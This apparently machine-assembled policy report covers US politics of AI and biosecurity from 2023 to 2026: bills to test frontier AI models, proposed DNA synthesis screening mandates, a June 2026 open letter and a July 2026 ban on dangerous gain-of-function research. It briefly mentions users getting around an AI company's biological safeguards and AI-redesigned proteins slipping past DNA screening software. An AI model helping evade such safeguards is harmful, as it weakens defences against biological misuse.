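Romney's approach made biology a reason to regulate AI companies themselves, but the April proposal covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The same threshold applied to models built for bioengineering. The proposal would not have covered Evo 2, the genome model that Hopkins wanted the government to test, although Evo 2 was above Biden's lower threshold for biological models.

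Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a tougher measure on 29 September 2025. Their bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program for the most powerful models. Developers would have to take part before releasing a model and, on request, hand over material such as its code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers that broke the rules would face penalties of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

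Each year, the department would also send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted that the bill gave the department no formal power to regulate developers, but argued that mandatory disclosure backed by fines was regulation in practice and would certainly grow. It also noted that the bill included no new funding.

Hawley and Blumenthal relied much less on biology than Romney had. They open the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) by citing risks to national security and public safety, which would cover a biological attack, but also to economic competitiveness, civil liberties and the labor market. The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Cruz, had fought for the moratorium. The committee had taken no action by June 2026.

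Blackburn revived the idea in March 2026 in a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act. The draft's contents list, from the Office of Senator Blackburn, includes a testing program with the same name as Hawley's and a section headed "Obligation to participate; enforcement and penalties". According to Alston Privacy (2026), the draft mostly followed the White House's priorities but differed from them on AI developers' liability and other subjects.

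### What different Republicans accept

Opponents of AI rules tend to treat the dangers of AI as speculative. Blaze Media's *Trump's AI plan prioritizes innovation over regulation* (2025) praised the Action Plan for putting innovation ahead of "hand-wringing about theoretical harms". Trump went further in September 2026, telling a technology conference by phone that fears about AI were "all a hoax" (IBTimes UK, *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*), but he was talking about robots and AI "taking over". People who hold this view can still worry about a terrorist who orders DNA, because the threat there is a person armed with a virus. Trump, Kratsios and Sacks have all put their names to binding controls on biology.

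Officials who treat AI as a security problem take its dangers more seriously. Clayton told senators at his confirmation hearing that when something is both an opportunity and a threat, "you better get your arms around it". Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, said the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work", according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He also warned that slowing down would not stop "other adversaries" from advancing. The task force accepts biosecurity as part of its job, but concern about foreign rivals gives its members reason to avoid burdening American AI companies as well as to protect the country from attack.

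Populists such as Hawley and Blackburn distrust AI companies and are the Republicans most willing to make developers submit to testing, which could cover biological risks. Their stated grievances, though, are mostly about children, workers and the power of technology companies, so biology is an extra reason for rules they would want anyway.

Libertarians usually oppose new regulation, and *Reason* lamented that the moratorium's defeat left nearly 100 state AI laws in force. But some libertarians now support DNA screening. In June 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, helped organize a letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. mattsbiodefense quotes *WIRED*'s description of the letter as "a rare source of agreement among libertarians, progressives, researchers and rival executives". Dean Ball, who works at the foundation and had helped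 draft the Action Plan, said it "seems like a reasonable thing for society to insist upon" that companies making the material for viruses check whether it is dangerous.

### Why biology was different

The threat of a foreign or terrorist attack helps explain why Republicans were willing to act at all. This explanation is consistent with Trump's ban on funding dangerous research in China and the Action Plan's placement of biosecurity alongside export controls. But it doesn't explain why the binding rules cover only DNA suppliers and laboratories. Foreign hackers are also a national security threat, yet the June 2026 order asked AI developers only for voluntary cooperation against them.

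A better explanation is that synthetic DNA is a physical product, which is easier to control. It passes from a known company to a named customer, and the largest suppliers were already screening orders. An AI model is harder to supervise, especially one that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall it or see who uses it. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the most capable commercial models run on their developers' own computers, so the government could require tests before release, as Romney and Hawley proposed.

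Requiring DNA screening also places almost no burden on AI companies. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI all signed the June letter, so Republicans could support the rule without fighting the industry. By contrast, when Trump considered a measure that affected the developers directly, he shortened the government's access from 90 days to 30 and kept participation voluntary. This is what one would expect if the burden on AI companies was decisive, but it doesn't explain why the administration wanted a DNA rule at all.

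The memory of COVID-19 gave Republicans their own reason to want strict controls on biology, and Trump's 2025 order on pathogen research carried the DNA rule into his second term. But biology appeared in neither the June 2026 order nor the exceptions to preemption, where one would expect it if the pandemic had also changed how Republicans thought about AI models. The pandemic seems to have affected their policy on laboratories and DNA much more than their policy on AI companies.

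A combination of these reasons fits the record best. COVID-19 and the fear of attack made controls on biology attractive, and DNA suppliers were a practical place to apply them. Because the controls cost AI companies nothing, they didn't face the objection that stopped most other proposals. This is an inference from what officials did, because the orders and plans don't explain why DNA suppliers should face binding rules when AI developers do not.

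### The duties AI developers avoid

The exception can also be seen as sparing AI developers legal duties. If AI makes biological weapons easier to build, it seems odd to regulate the companies that sell DNA instead. The Congressional Research Service observes that the November 2026 screening policy makes suppliers and their customers responsible for compliance, and "not necessarily" the developers of AI models or biological design tools.

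Screening is also only one place where a government could act. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade et al., 2026) divides prevention into general AI models, biological data, biological AI tools, and DNA screening together with laboratory rules. Federal duties are concentrated in the last area. Developers' own precautions vary widely. An Epoch AI survey cited by mattsbiodefense found that fewer than 1.5% of more than 1,100 biological AI models had any safeguards against misuse. Larger companies do more, but in September 2026 Anthropic reported that some users had got around its biological safeguards. It described these users as working scientists and did not claim they meant harm.

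AI companies also have a commercial interest in the arrangement. OpenAI announced a biodefense program on the day of the June letter, and mattsbiodefense remarked that AI companies were selling the "antidote" to their own "poison", but still considered mandatory screening obviously a good idea and thought AI would be needed to do it well.

Not all of the companies' public positions fit the accusation. In the same month as the letter, Anthropic also proposed that governments require developers of the most powerful models to test for catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, publish the results and answer to a government agency. A company that wanted only to shift responsibility onto DNA suppliers would have had little reason to propose this.

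The accusation fits the administration better. If officials had simply decided to start with DNA, they could have let states experiment with rules for developers. Instead, in December 2025, Trump directed his government to challenge state AI laws and made no exception for those about biological weapons.

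## Bills in Congress and the people behind them, 2023 to 2026

Congress could act on biological threats from AI without regulating AI companies by passing a law on DNA orders. A law could also cover people who take no federal money, since grant conditions don't apply to them. Members of both parties proposed such laws from 2023 onward, but none of the main proposals had become law by mid-November 2026.

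### The first bills

In 2023, a few months before President Biden's AI order, Representative Anna Eshoo of California and Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, both Democrats, introduced the Securing Gene Synthesis Act. Eshoo had already urged the White House to address AI and biosecurity. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) credits the bill with first proposing mandatory screening standards. In the Washington Examiner article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* (2026), Anemone Franz, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, writes that the bill would have required the government to verify that suppliers screened their orders and federal agencies to buy only from verified suppliers.

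Senators John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, proposed the Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act, which combined screening requirements with guidance for suppliers. Senators added it to a 2023 package to renew the main law on preparing for health emergencies, but Congress did not pass the package before its term ended.

Markey and Budd also introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act, which would have required HHS's preparedness office to assess whether AI could help someone develop new pathogens or biological weapons. The bill addressed the government's own readiness and placed no new requirements on DNA suppliers or AI developers.

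House Republicans were investigating a possible laboratory leak in the same year, but supporters of DNA screening mostly talked about AI. Julia Brownley, a California Democrat, led a letter asking OSTP for a screening framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation counts five Republicans and five Democrats among the signers. In *Brownley leads bipartisan bicameral effort to establish biosecurity guardrails in DNA research*, published by her office, Representative Bill Foster said the spread of AI made it necessary to protect biotechnology from "bad actors".

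In June 2024 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a temporary body that advises Congress, proposed something close to a national mandate for DNA suppliers. Its *Strengthening Gene Synthesis Security* (2024) called for baseline security standards for every supplier based in the United States or shipping there, and for joint exercises in which the government and industry would check that suppliers met them.

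A case in California had meanwhile drawn lawmakers' attention to private laboratories. In December 2022, a city code officer in Reedley found an unlicensed laboratory in a warehouse. A House committee on competition with China investigated and reported in November 2023 that the warehouse had held thousands of samples, some labeled with the names of dangerous pathogens. The laboratory was a private business, so rules attached to research grants did not apply to it.

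Mehta and Hopkins list "biosecurity-related incidents" among the sources of political support for screening. The Reedley case, though, is a weak argument for screening DNA orders. Stored samples alarmed the committee, which did not show that anyone had built a virus from purchased DNA. The case is better evidence that a private laboratory can operate for some time without any health agency knowing.

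### Standards without a mandate

The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, the bill that has advanced furthest, would fund research at NIST on how to screen well but would not require anyone to screen. Tech Policy Press' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2024) reports that the House Science Committee approved a first version in September 2024. That version expired when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*.

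Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, reintroduced the *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* as H.R. 3029 with Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican. The House passed it on 20 July 2026 under a procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. Under the text printed in the Congressional Record (2026), NIST would test ways to make screening more accurate, and study how to protect databases of dangerous sequences and how a supplier could prove that its system works. NIST would also form a consortium of companies, universities, nonprofits and customers, and report the group's findings to Congress within 18 months of its first meeting.

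The bill authorizes $5 million a year for five years, but takes this from funds already authorized for NIST's laboratories. Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the Science Committee, told the House that the bill "does not create a new regulatory regime". That probably helps explain why it passed so easily. Salinas said that AI systems for designing DNA made better safeguards necessary, and she named Twist Bioscience, a large DNA supplier in her district, as the kind of company that would benefit. Neither mentioned COVID-19 or gain-of-function research in the debate.

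A careless supplier could ignore NIST's standards without penalty, so H.R. 3029 would not close the gap that worried biosecurity groups. But a mandate would be hard to enforce without such standards, which the 2024 screening framework lacked. The Senate received the bill on 21 July and sent it to the Commerce Committee, according to the bill tracker ModernAction.

### The Cotton–Klobuchar bill

Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced a much stronger bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), on 29 January 2026. It would make screening a legal duty for suppliers whether or not their customers take federal money.

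The duty would apply to anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or synthesis machines, to people in the United States. Foreign companies would have to comply when selling to American customers, but the bill would not cover American companies' exports. The definition mentions resellers of machines but not of DNA, so a firm that buys finished DNA and resells it might argue that the duty doesn't apply to it.

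The Commerce Department would have one year to write the rules and would have to review them at least every two years. It would also keep an official list of sequences of concern, which suppliers had long wanted. Officials could add a sequence provisionally if a new threat appeared, and they would have to keep the list confidential.

A supplier would have to check each order against the list, verify the customer's identity, and confirm that the customer had a legitimate purpose. It would also need a way to report suspect orders to a shared system without exposing customers' private data. The system would look for buyers who had split a dangerous sequence among several companies. The Commerce Department or an outside organization it chose would run the system.

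Auditors would check suppliers' work and send them test orders at random intervals. A supplier that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem before it lost its certification. Test orders matter because a company can have good written procedures but not follow them. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that in recent tests several American companies shipped fragments of tightly controlled viruses to home addresses without asking about the buyer.

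The attorney general could sue a supplier that broke the screening rules or gave false information. A court could order the supplier to stop, and could award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual or $750,000 against a company. The bill does not specify whether those limits apply to each violation, and its enforcement clause mistakenly refers to a subparagraph that does not exist.

These penalties would fall mainly on suppliers, unlike those in President Trump's May 2025 order, which fell on universities and other grant holders. Cotton and Klobuchar's bill would keep a purchasing rule for people who receive federal funds, but it sets no fine for breaking the rule.

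Several provisions would reduce the burden on ordinary science. Suppliers could offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record, and could skip customer checks for clearly harmless products. If they could not tell whether an order was dangerous, they could ask the government for help.

The bill sets no minimum length for the sequences that suppliers must check, although Franz says recent proposals commonly aim to lower it from 200 nucleotides to 50. It does not expressly require suppliers to keep records, though an auditor would have trouble working without them. It would replace earlier voluntary federal guidelines but has no clause overriding state laws.

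The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act never mentions artificial intelligence. It refers to the growing "ability to design novel nucleic acid sequences" and directs NIST to develop prototype software that predicts what a sequence does. But Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the bill because AI could make it easier for malicious people to design and obtain dangerous sequences, according to Rocco, in *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*.

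An experiment that Franz describes shows why a list alone may not be enough. Researchers led by Microsoft used AI to redesign proteins of concern, and some of the new versions got past DNA companies' screening software. After the developers improved the software, it missed only about 3% of the problematic sequences. This is encouraging because it suggests that companies can quickly repair a known weakness, but they may need someone to find it first, which is an argument for the bill's random tests.

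Gain-of-function research does not appear in the bill either, but one provision could affect it. OSTP would have 90 days to assess all federal oversight of biosecurity and biosafety and write a plan to improve it. It would also have to advise Congress on whether to combine that oversight in one body, possibly a new one. Critics of gain-of-function research had long wanted decisions about dangerous experiments moved away from the agencies that fund them, and such a body might do that. But the bill requires only a review and whatever changes officials can make under existing law.

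Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, trace this part of the bill to NSCEB's recommendations. Writing for the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group, they see the review as a practical first step for a country that lacks clear oversight of biological risks. The senators call DNA screening a "stopgap" while the government works out a wider strategy.

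Senator Tom Cotton's office lists endorsements of the bill from NSCEB, the suppliers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, and Aclid, which sells screening software. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chairs. The American Institute of Physics page *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* shows that Klobuchar was still the only cosponsor in late April 2026 and lists no action after the bill's introduction.

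### The House bill

A House counterpart, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August 2026. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* gives its purpose as improving the security of DNA and RNA synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce" and records its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The wording matters because the Constitution lets Congress regulate such commerce whether or not federal money is involved. The word "foreign" may also mean that the bill covers exports, but the title alone isn't enough to confirm that.

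In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative on 12 November, Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan write that each of the two bills has strengths and urge sponsors to merge them. They want the combined law to cover sales to foreign customers as well as American ones, which would go beyond S. 3741. They also want NIST to test screening systems against sequences designed with AI. Their other main requests, a one-year deadline for the Commerce Department's rules and a review every two years, are already in the Senate bill.

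### Cost, jurisdiction and capture

A mandate would spread the cost of screening to suppliers that now avoid it. Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA supplier Ansa Biotechnologies, supports a mandate but acknowledges in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that checks are expensive, delay some orders and sometimes force a company to turn away business. Suppliers would probably pass part of the expense on to scientists.

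Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, argue that screening would cost little compared with its benefit. They cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening, and they expect a broadly similar result in the United States. Such estimates depend heavily on how likely an attack is and how many people it would harm, which nobody can measure well. Even if the true benefit were half as large, screening would still be worth more than it cost. Critics would need to show that the estimate exaggerates the benefit several times over, or that American suppliers would face much higher costs.

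Jurisdiction is a harder problem. Congress can regulate sales to Americans, but the attorney general would have trouble collecting damages from a foreign company with no property in the United States. Franz thinks Chinese suppliers would adopt American standards to keep their American customers. That is plausible for a large company with a reputation to protect, but less so for a small one that could ship a few packages and disappear.

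Authority is also divided inside Washington. HHS and OSTP had set earlier screening policy, but Cotton and Klobuchar's bill would put the Commerce Department in charge. Commerce already contains NIST and has experience regulating trade, but it knows less about disease than HHS, so the bill would have it consult other agencies. In Congress, different committees handle health emergencies, research standards and commerce, so a sponsor may need the support of several chairmen who have other priorities. Mehta and Hopkins name jurisdiction and congressional gridlock as obstacles.

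Another objection is that large suppliers could use the rules to protect themselves from competition, which economists call regulatory capture. The concern is reasonable because the companies asking for a mandate already screen, so a mandate would raise their rivals' costs more than their own. Some would also gain directly. Aclid, for example, would have more potential customers if every supplier had to screen.

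In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde and colleagues argue the reverse, that uniform standards protect against capture. A clear test that any company can pass leaves less room for favoritism than a requirement to use a particular product or belong to a particular industry group. Much would therefore depend on how the Commerce Department wrote the rules and whom it chose to run the shared system for detecting divided orders.

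S. 3741 has no exemption for small suppliers. An exemption would ease the burden on new companies, but attackers would then know which suppliers to use. The bill's offer of technical help is a better way to support small firms, if Congress funds it. The faster review for established institutions could be unfair, since a scientist at a new company might wait longer than one at a famous university for the same harmless DNA.

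### The open letter of June 2026

On 3 June 2026, scientists, executives and former officials published a letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. The main organizers were the Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes innovation, and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). NSCEB (2026) counted 69 signers from AI and national security that week, and more people signed later.

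The signers wanted the law to cover synthesis machines as well as DNA orders. They also asked suppliers to keep records of orders and sequences, so that investigators could trace a threat that had passed the initial screening. They wanted Congress to act "this session" but did not endorse a particular bill or say which agency should write the rules. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) contains the full text and list of names.

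The letter's careful wording allowed a wide coalition to sign it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher known for his skepticism about claims made for AI. The signers wrote that AI systems now outperform expert virologists on questions about difficult laboratory procedures, but called the evidence about present-day danger "genuinely mixed". They added that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

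AI companies could back a DNA screening mandate that placed no duties on them, and some also wanted Congress to pass bills that would help them develop AI for biology. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs later endorsed S. 3741, the screening bill, together with four other biotechnology bills, according to NSCEB (2026). At least two of the others would make biological data easier to use for training AI models.

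DNA suppliers had been asking for binding rules for years. Executives from the suppliers Twist Bioscience, Ansa and ATUM all signed. As Gammack explains, a company that skips screening can win an order that a careful competitor delays or refuses. A mandate would remove that advantage and make it less likely that a single careless company would cause a disaster that damaged the whole industry.

Conservatives supported a mandate for several reasons. Franz, who did not sign the letter, argued that it would turn existing industry practice into law instead of creating a new regulatory system. She also said it would protect American companies and make Chinese ones meet American standards. FAI emphasized the breadth of the agreement and the urgency of the problem. The executive director of American Compass, a conservative group that favors a more active government role in the economy, also signed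 the letter. A mandate fits that outlook, although the letter does not give individual signers' reasons.

The signers also suggested that states consider their own requirements for DNA suppliers, based on federal and industry guidelines so that the rules would be consistent. Among them were the head of Microsoft AI and Meta's chief AI officer, even though stopping state AI laws had been a top priority for both companies a year earlier. Gammack gave California credit for considering a screening bill, Assembly Bill 1864, but warned that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to get around.

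### Who sponsored what

If the fight over gain-of-function research had directly produced the bills on DNA and AI, the same politicians would probably have led both efforts. The table compares the leading sponsors of prominent measures in each area.

| Subject | Measure | Led by |
|---|---|---|
| **Pathogen research** | Risky Research Review Act: an independent board that could block federal funding | Rand Paul (R) |
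| **Pathogen research** | Viral Gain of Function Research Moratorium Act: no federal research grants to institutions doing such work on potential pandemic pathogens | Roger Marshall (R) |
| **Origin of COVID-19** | COVID-19 Origin Act: release of intelligence about the Wuhan laboratory | Josh Hawley (R), Mike Braun (R) |
| **DNA orders** | Securing Gene Synthesis Act | Anna Eshoo (D), Edward Markey (D) |
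| **DNA orders** | Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act | John Hickenlooper (D), Ted Budd (R) |
| **AI and biology** | Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act | Edward Markey (D), Ted Budd (R) |
| **DNA orders** | Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act | Andrea Salinas (D), Rich McCormick (R) |
| **DNA orders** | Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Tom Cotton (R), Amy Klobuchar (D) |

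No one who led any of the three measures on pathogen research and COVID-19 also led any of the five bills on DNA or AI. Republicans led all three measures, while all five bills had a Democratic leader and four also had a Republican one.

The comparison includes only the leading sponsors of selected bills, so a senator could have cosponsored or voted for measures of both kinds without appearing twice. It is good evidence that different people organized the two efforts, but it does not show how much support the efforts shared.

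A likely reason for the division in 2023 is that the two efforts asked the government to do different things. Paul wanted to restrain public spending on dangerous experiments, and in 2021 the Senate had adopted his amendment against funding gain-of-function research in China. A screening mandate would regulate private sales, which a libertarian might resist even if he feared the same viruses. Committee assignments do not explain the division, since Paul, Marshall, Markey, Hickenlooper and Budd all sat on the Senate health committee in 2023.

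Hawley worked on both COVID-19 and AI but did not link them through DNA orders. His 2023 law, which passed both chambers unanimously, dealt with intelligence about the pandemic's origin. His 2025 bill with Richard Blumenthal would make AI developers submit to testing for many dangers, including biological ones. His record shows that one senator could distrust both virologists and AI companies, but it does little to explain where the DNA bills came from.

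Budd and Markey each helped lead two of the bills from 2023. Their partnership focused on health preparedness and AI, and it began almost two years before Trump's order on pathogen research. Markey is also the clearest example of someone who supports binding DNA rules for reasons unrelated to Republican anger over the Wuhan laboratory.

Cotton is the closest link between the two disputes. In early 2020 he was among the first senators to suggest publicly that the virus might have come from a Wuhan laboratory, and six years later he led the strongest Senate bill on DNA orders. The bill would also have officials review laboratory safety across the government. But its text is about malicious buyers and competition with foreign adversaries, and Evans and colleagues name NSCEB as an inspiration. Cotton's suspicion about the pandemic's origin may have made him more interested in biosecurity, but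 the bill doesn't show that it did.

McCormick is a similar link in the House. He served on the subcommittee whose Republican majority concluded that COVID-19 likely came from a laboratory or research accident, and he helped lead the bill on NIST standards. On 9 September 2026, he and Babin asked three research agencies, including the National Institutes of Health, about security risks from biotechnology and AI, according to National Law Review's *House Bill Seeks Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security* (2026). They also asked whether the agencies needed new legal powers. Legis1 reported that McCormick's subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on biotechnology and biosecurity for the following week.

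The overlap is much clearer outside Congress. Richard Ebright and Bryce Nickels, the Rutgers scientists who had criticized how the government carried out its 2025 pause, signed the June letter. They had founded Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against dangerous pathogen research. Gerald Parker, who reportedly led the drafting of Trump's 2025 order, also signed. Jesse Bloom and David Relman, who had helped organize a 2021 letter in *Science* calling for a serious investigation of both a natural origin and a laboratory accident, signed too.

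These signatures show that some prominent critics of gain-of-function research support mandatory DNA screening, but not that they started the campaign for it. Its organizers came from technology policy, and many other signers had worked on biosecurity since long before COVID-19. People drawn in by the pathogen dispute seem to have supported the DNA bills more than they led the work on them.

### What lapses in January 2027

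Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will die when the current Congress ends. That includes H.R. 3029, even though the House has approved it, as well as S. 3741 and H.R. 10197. Sponsors could reintroduce the same text, but committees would have to start over.

The same deadline applies to several bills on the government's readiness for biological threats from AI. The Congressional Research Service lists S. 3952, which would have NIST develop AI standards and evaluation tools and includes a proposal to guard against the use of AI to develop biological and chemical threats. S. 4363 would require the next federal biodefense assessment to cover the risks of engineering biology. S. 4069 would set standards for preparing biological data for AI models, so it is at least as much about helping developers as about security.

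The annual defense bill is another possible route, since Congress passes one almost every year. In its August 2026 newsletter, NSCEB highlighted biotechnology provisions from the House and Senate committee versions. These cover matters such as research prizes and shelf-stable blood, but not DNA orders. The newsletter included only a selection, so the bills could still contain a smaller provision on DNA orders. Leaders could also add one during final negotiations.

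Supporters will lose an ally in Congress at about the same time, when NSCEB's legal authority expires on 31 December 2026 (NSCEB, 2026). Severance and Jordan have already set a target of passing a combined DNA bill early in the next Congress.

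## The July 2026 ban on dangerous gain-of-function research and its treatment of AI

On 20 July 2026, the day the House passed its bill on DNA screening standards, OSTP approved the pathogen policy that President Trump had ordered in May 2025. The policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research and for research with certain foreign partners. A short passage on AI lets scientists use federal money to design new biological agents on a computer as long as they don't plan to make them.

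HHS and NIH released the policy on 28 July. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya defended it that day in the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), he gave three principles: some research is too risky to pursue, everyone in biomedical research must watch for risks, and researchers, institutions and funders must answer for how they evaluate and report those risks.

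Bhattacharya ended by comparing federally funded researchers to the physicist Enrico Fermi, who started the first nuclear chain reaction in Chicago in 1942. In Bhattacharya's account, Fermi went ahead only after calculating that the chance of blowing up the city was zero. Bhattacharya wrote that the researchers "will take the same care that Fermi did" (quoted in Wain-Hobson, 2026, *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*). But nobody can calculate the chance that an altered virus will escape and spread, so the policy has to rely on what experts would expect.

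The day after the release, the Senate's homeland security committee questioned Anthony Fauci, who had led NIH's infectious-disease institute when it helped fund research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Nextgov called the hearing contentious and reported that it brought new attention to the lab-leak theory. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, who had written a book accusing Fauci of funding dangerous research, said the government was replacing "weak oversight with clear, enforceable safeguards", according to tdefender's *Trump Bans Most But Not All ‘Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research’*. Neither the policy nor NIH's announcement explains the eight days between approval and release, so the release may have come just before the hearing by coincidence. The policy does not mention COVID-19.

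### What the ban covers

Research with a biological agent counts as DGOF if it could have "significant negative societal consequences" and it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. OSTP took the seven from Trump's order, and they include making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment. OSTP widened one of them to cover making animals or plants, as well as people, more susceptible to an agent. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things.

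The order had covered only research that would "seek or achieve" an outcome. OSTP added "substantial risk", which also covers scientists who do not want a dangerous result but have good reason to expect one.

OSTP also defined the consequences that make research dangerous, which Trump had not done. They include serious harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples are a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and the loss of trade in an important farm product. The definition helps but is still broad. A study of how a bacterium becomes resistant to a veterinary drug could now fall under the ban if the resistant strain might cause heavy losses to farmers.

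Wain-Hobson, who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, notes that the ban covers experiments like the recreation of the 1918 influenza virus and the H5N1 bird-flu studies that started the dispute in 2011. The 2024 policy would have allowed such work after the funding department reviewed it.

It is unclear how much an experiment's benefits can count. OSTP states that some research should not go ahead "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition calls for weighing possible medical benefits against the harm. Officials could use that footnote when deciding whether a vaccine project is dangerous, but the ban leaves no obvious room to weigh benefits once they decide that it is.

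### The "potential" category

Research that "could potentially" lead to one of the seven outcomes, with similarly serious consequences, belongs to a separate category called potential DGOF research. The government can still fund it, but only after an independent body has reviewed it to make sure it is not DGOF research.

The two categories differ in how likely the outcome is. For potential DGOF research, which needs review, OSTP kept the 2024 policy's test of a "non-trivial likelihood". Projects with a "substantial risk" of the outcome are ineligible for funding, but OSTP does not say where a non-trivial likelihood becomes a substantial risk.

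Some opponents of gain-of-function research see the category as a loophole. Fleetwood, in *New Trump Admin Policy Permits Gain-of-Function Experiment Funding Under New Definition*, objects that it uses the same seven outcomes as the ban, so taxpayers will keep paying for experiments that make pathogens more harmful. He is right that some experiments with a real chance of making pathogens more harmful can still be funded. But a scientist who intends that result cannot use this category, and anyone who does use it must submit a plan to change the experiment so that it does not become DGOF research. Whether the category is a loophole will depend on how strictly reviewers apply that requirement.

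### Foreign research

The policy bans federal funding for any life-science research in a "country of concern", and for research elsewhere outside the United States by an institution or person of concern. The ban therefore applies to a harmless study of crop genetics as well as to work on viruses. The director of national intelligence and the secretaries of state, agriculture and health must draw up the list of these countries, institutions and people, which the policy calls "entities of concern".

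Agencies have to look more closely at research in other countries that could reasonably threaten public health, the economy or national security. If a country's oversight falls short of American standards, an agency can fund such research there only after assessing the threat and whether the institution can supervise the research properly.

### Who reviews a project

The review starts with the scientist in charge, who must decide before applying for federal money whether the project is or could be DGOF research. The scientist must also confirm the answer in writing. If the project may be DGOF research, the scientist and a committee at the institution prepare a first analysis of the risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. A designated official at the institution also certifies that the institution's applications are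 accurate.

If an agency is interested in funding a potential DGOF project, the scientist and the committee write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. These go to a single review body for the whole government, with members from fields such as microbiology, ethics, law enforcement and cybersecurity. The body should give its recommendation within 90 days.

Critics of the old system had wanted an outside body to make the decision. GAO notes that bills introduced in both chambers in March 2025 would have created an independent board to review and approve funding for high-risk research. OSTP's version is weaker because the funding agencies set up the body, government officials can sit on it, and it only makes a recommendation. OSTP does not say what happens if an agency disagrees. Still, a single body reviewing projects for every agency is further removed from the scientists seeking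 funding than a panel inside the department that would fund them.

Fleetwood also asks whether the public will learn who the reviewers are and what they recommend. The policy partly addresses this by requiring the body to provide its members' names and publish a report on its recommendations every year, leaving out sensitive information. The policy does not specify who chooses the members.

Agencies can ask for a faster review, within 30 days, if a project is necessary to respond to a declared health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security. Bryce Nickels had said that officials argued over whether they could bypass the process on national security grounds. The final text does not let agencies bypass the review.

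### Penalties and audits

A scientist who discovers that a funded project may have become DGOF research must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. If the scientist fails to recognize and report an unexpected result, both the scientist and the institution can face the order's penalties, which include loss of funding and exclusion for up to five years. OSTP therefore expects scientists to notice unexpected dangerous results as well as to be honest about predicted ones.

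OSTP also kept the order's link to the False Claims Act. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) lists this link as one of the main enforcement risks for institutions.

The review body may randomly audit up to 25% of "negative attestations" each year, the signed statements in which scientists declare that their projects do not fall under the policy. Gerald Parker had asked in 2024 how the government would verify such claims, and the audits are a partial answer. But the body could audit none. Every application for federal life-science money needs a statement, so checking even a small share could be a lot of work for people who must also review projects.

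Institutions that receive federal life-science funding must report privately funded DGOF and potential DGOF research every year. OSTP only "strongly encouraged" institutions without such funding to adopt similar oversight, though it warned that failing to do so might count against them if they later applied for grants. It acknowledged that stopping all such research in the United States would require Congress to act.

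### The line between designing and making

The policy applies to proposals that include plans to create or modify a biological agent that would meet either definition, even if the idea for the agent came from a computer. It allows "purely computational" research, such as developing models and software or using them to "design novel forms of biological agents", unless an entity of concern is involved.

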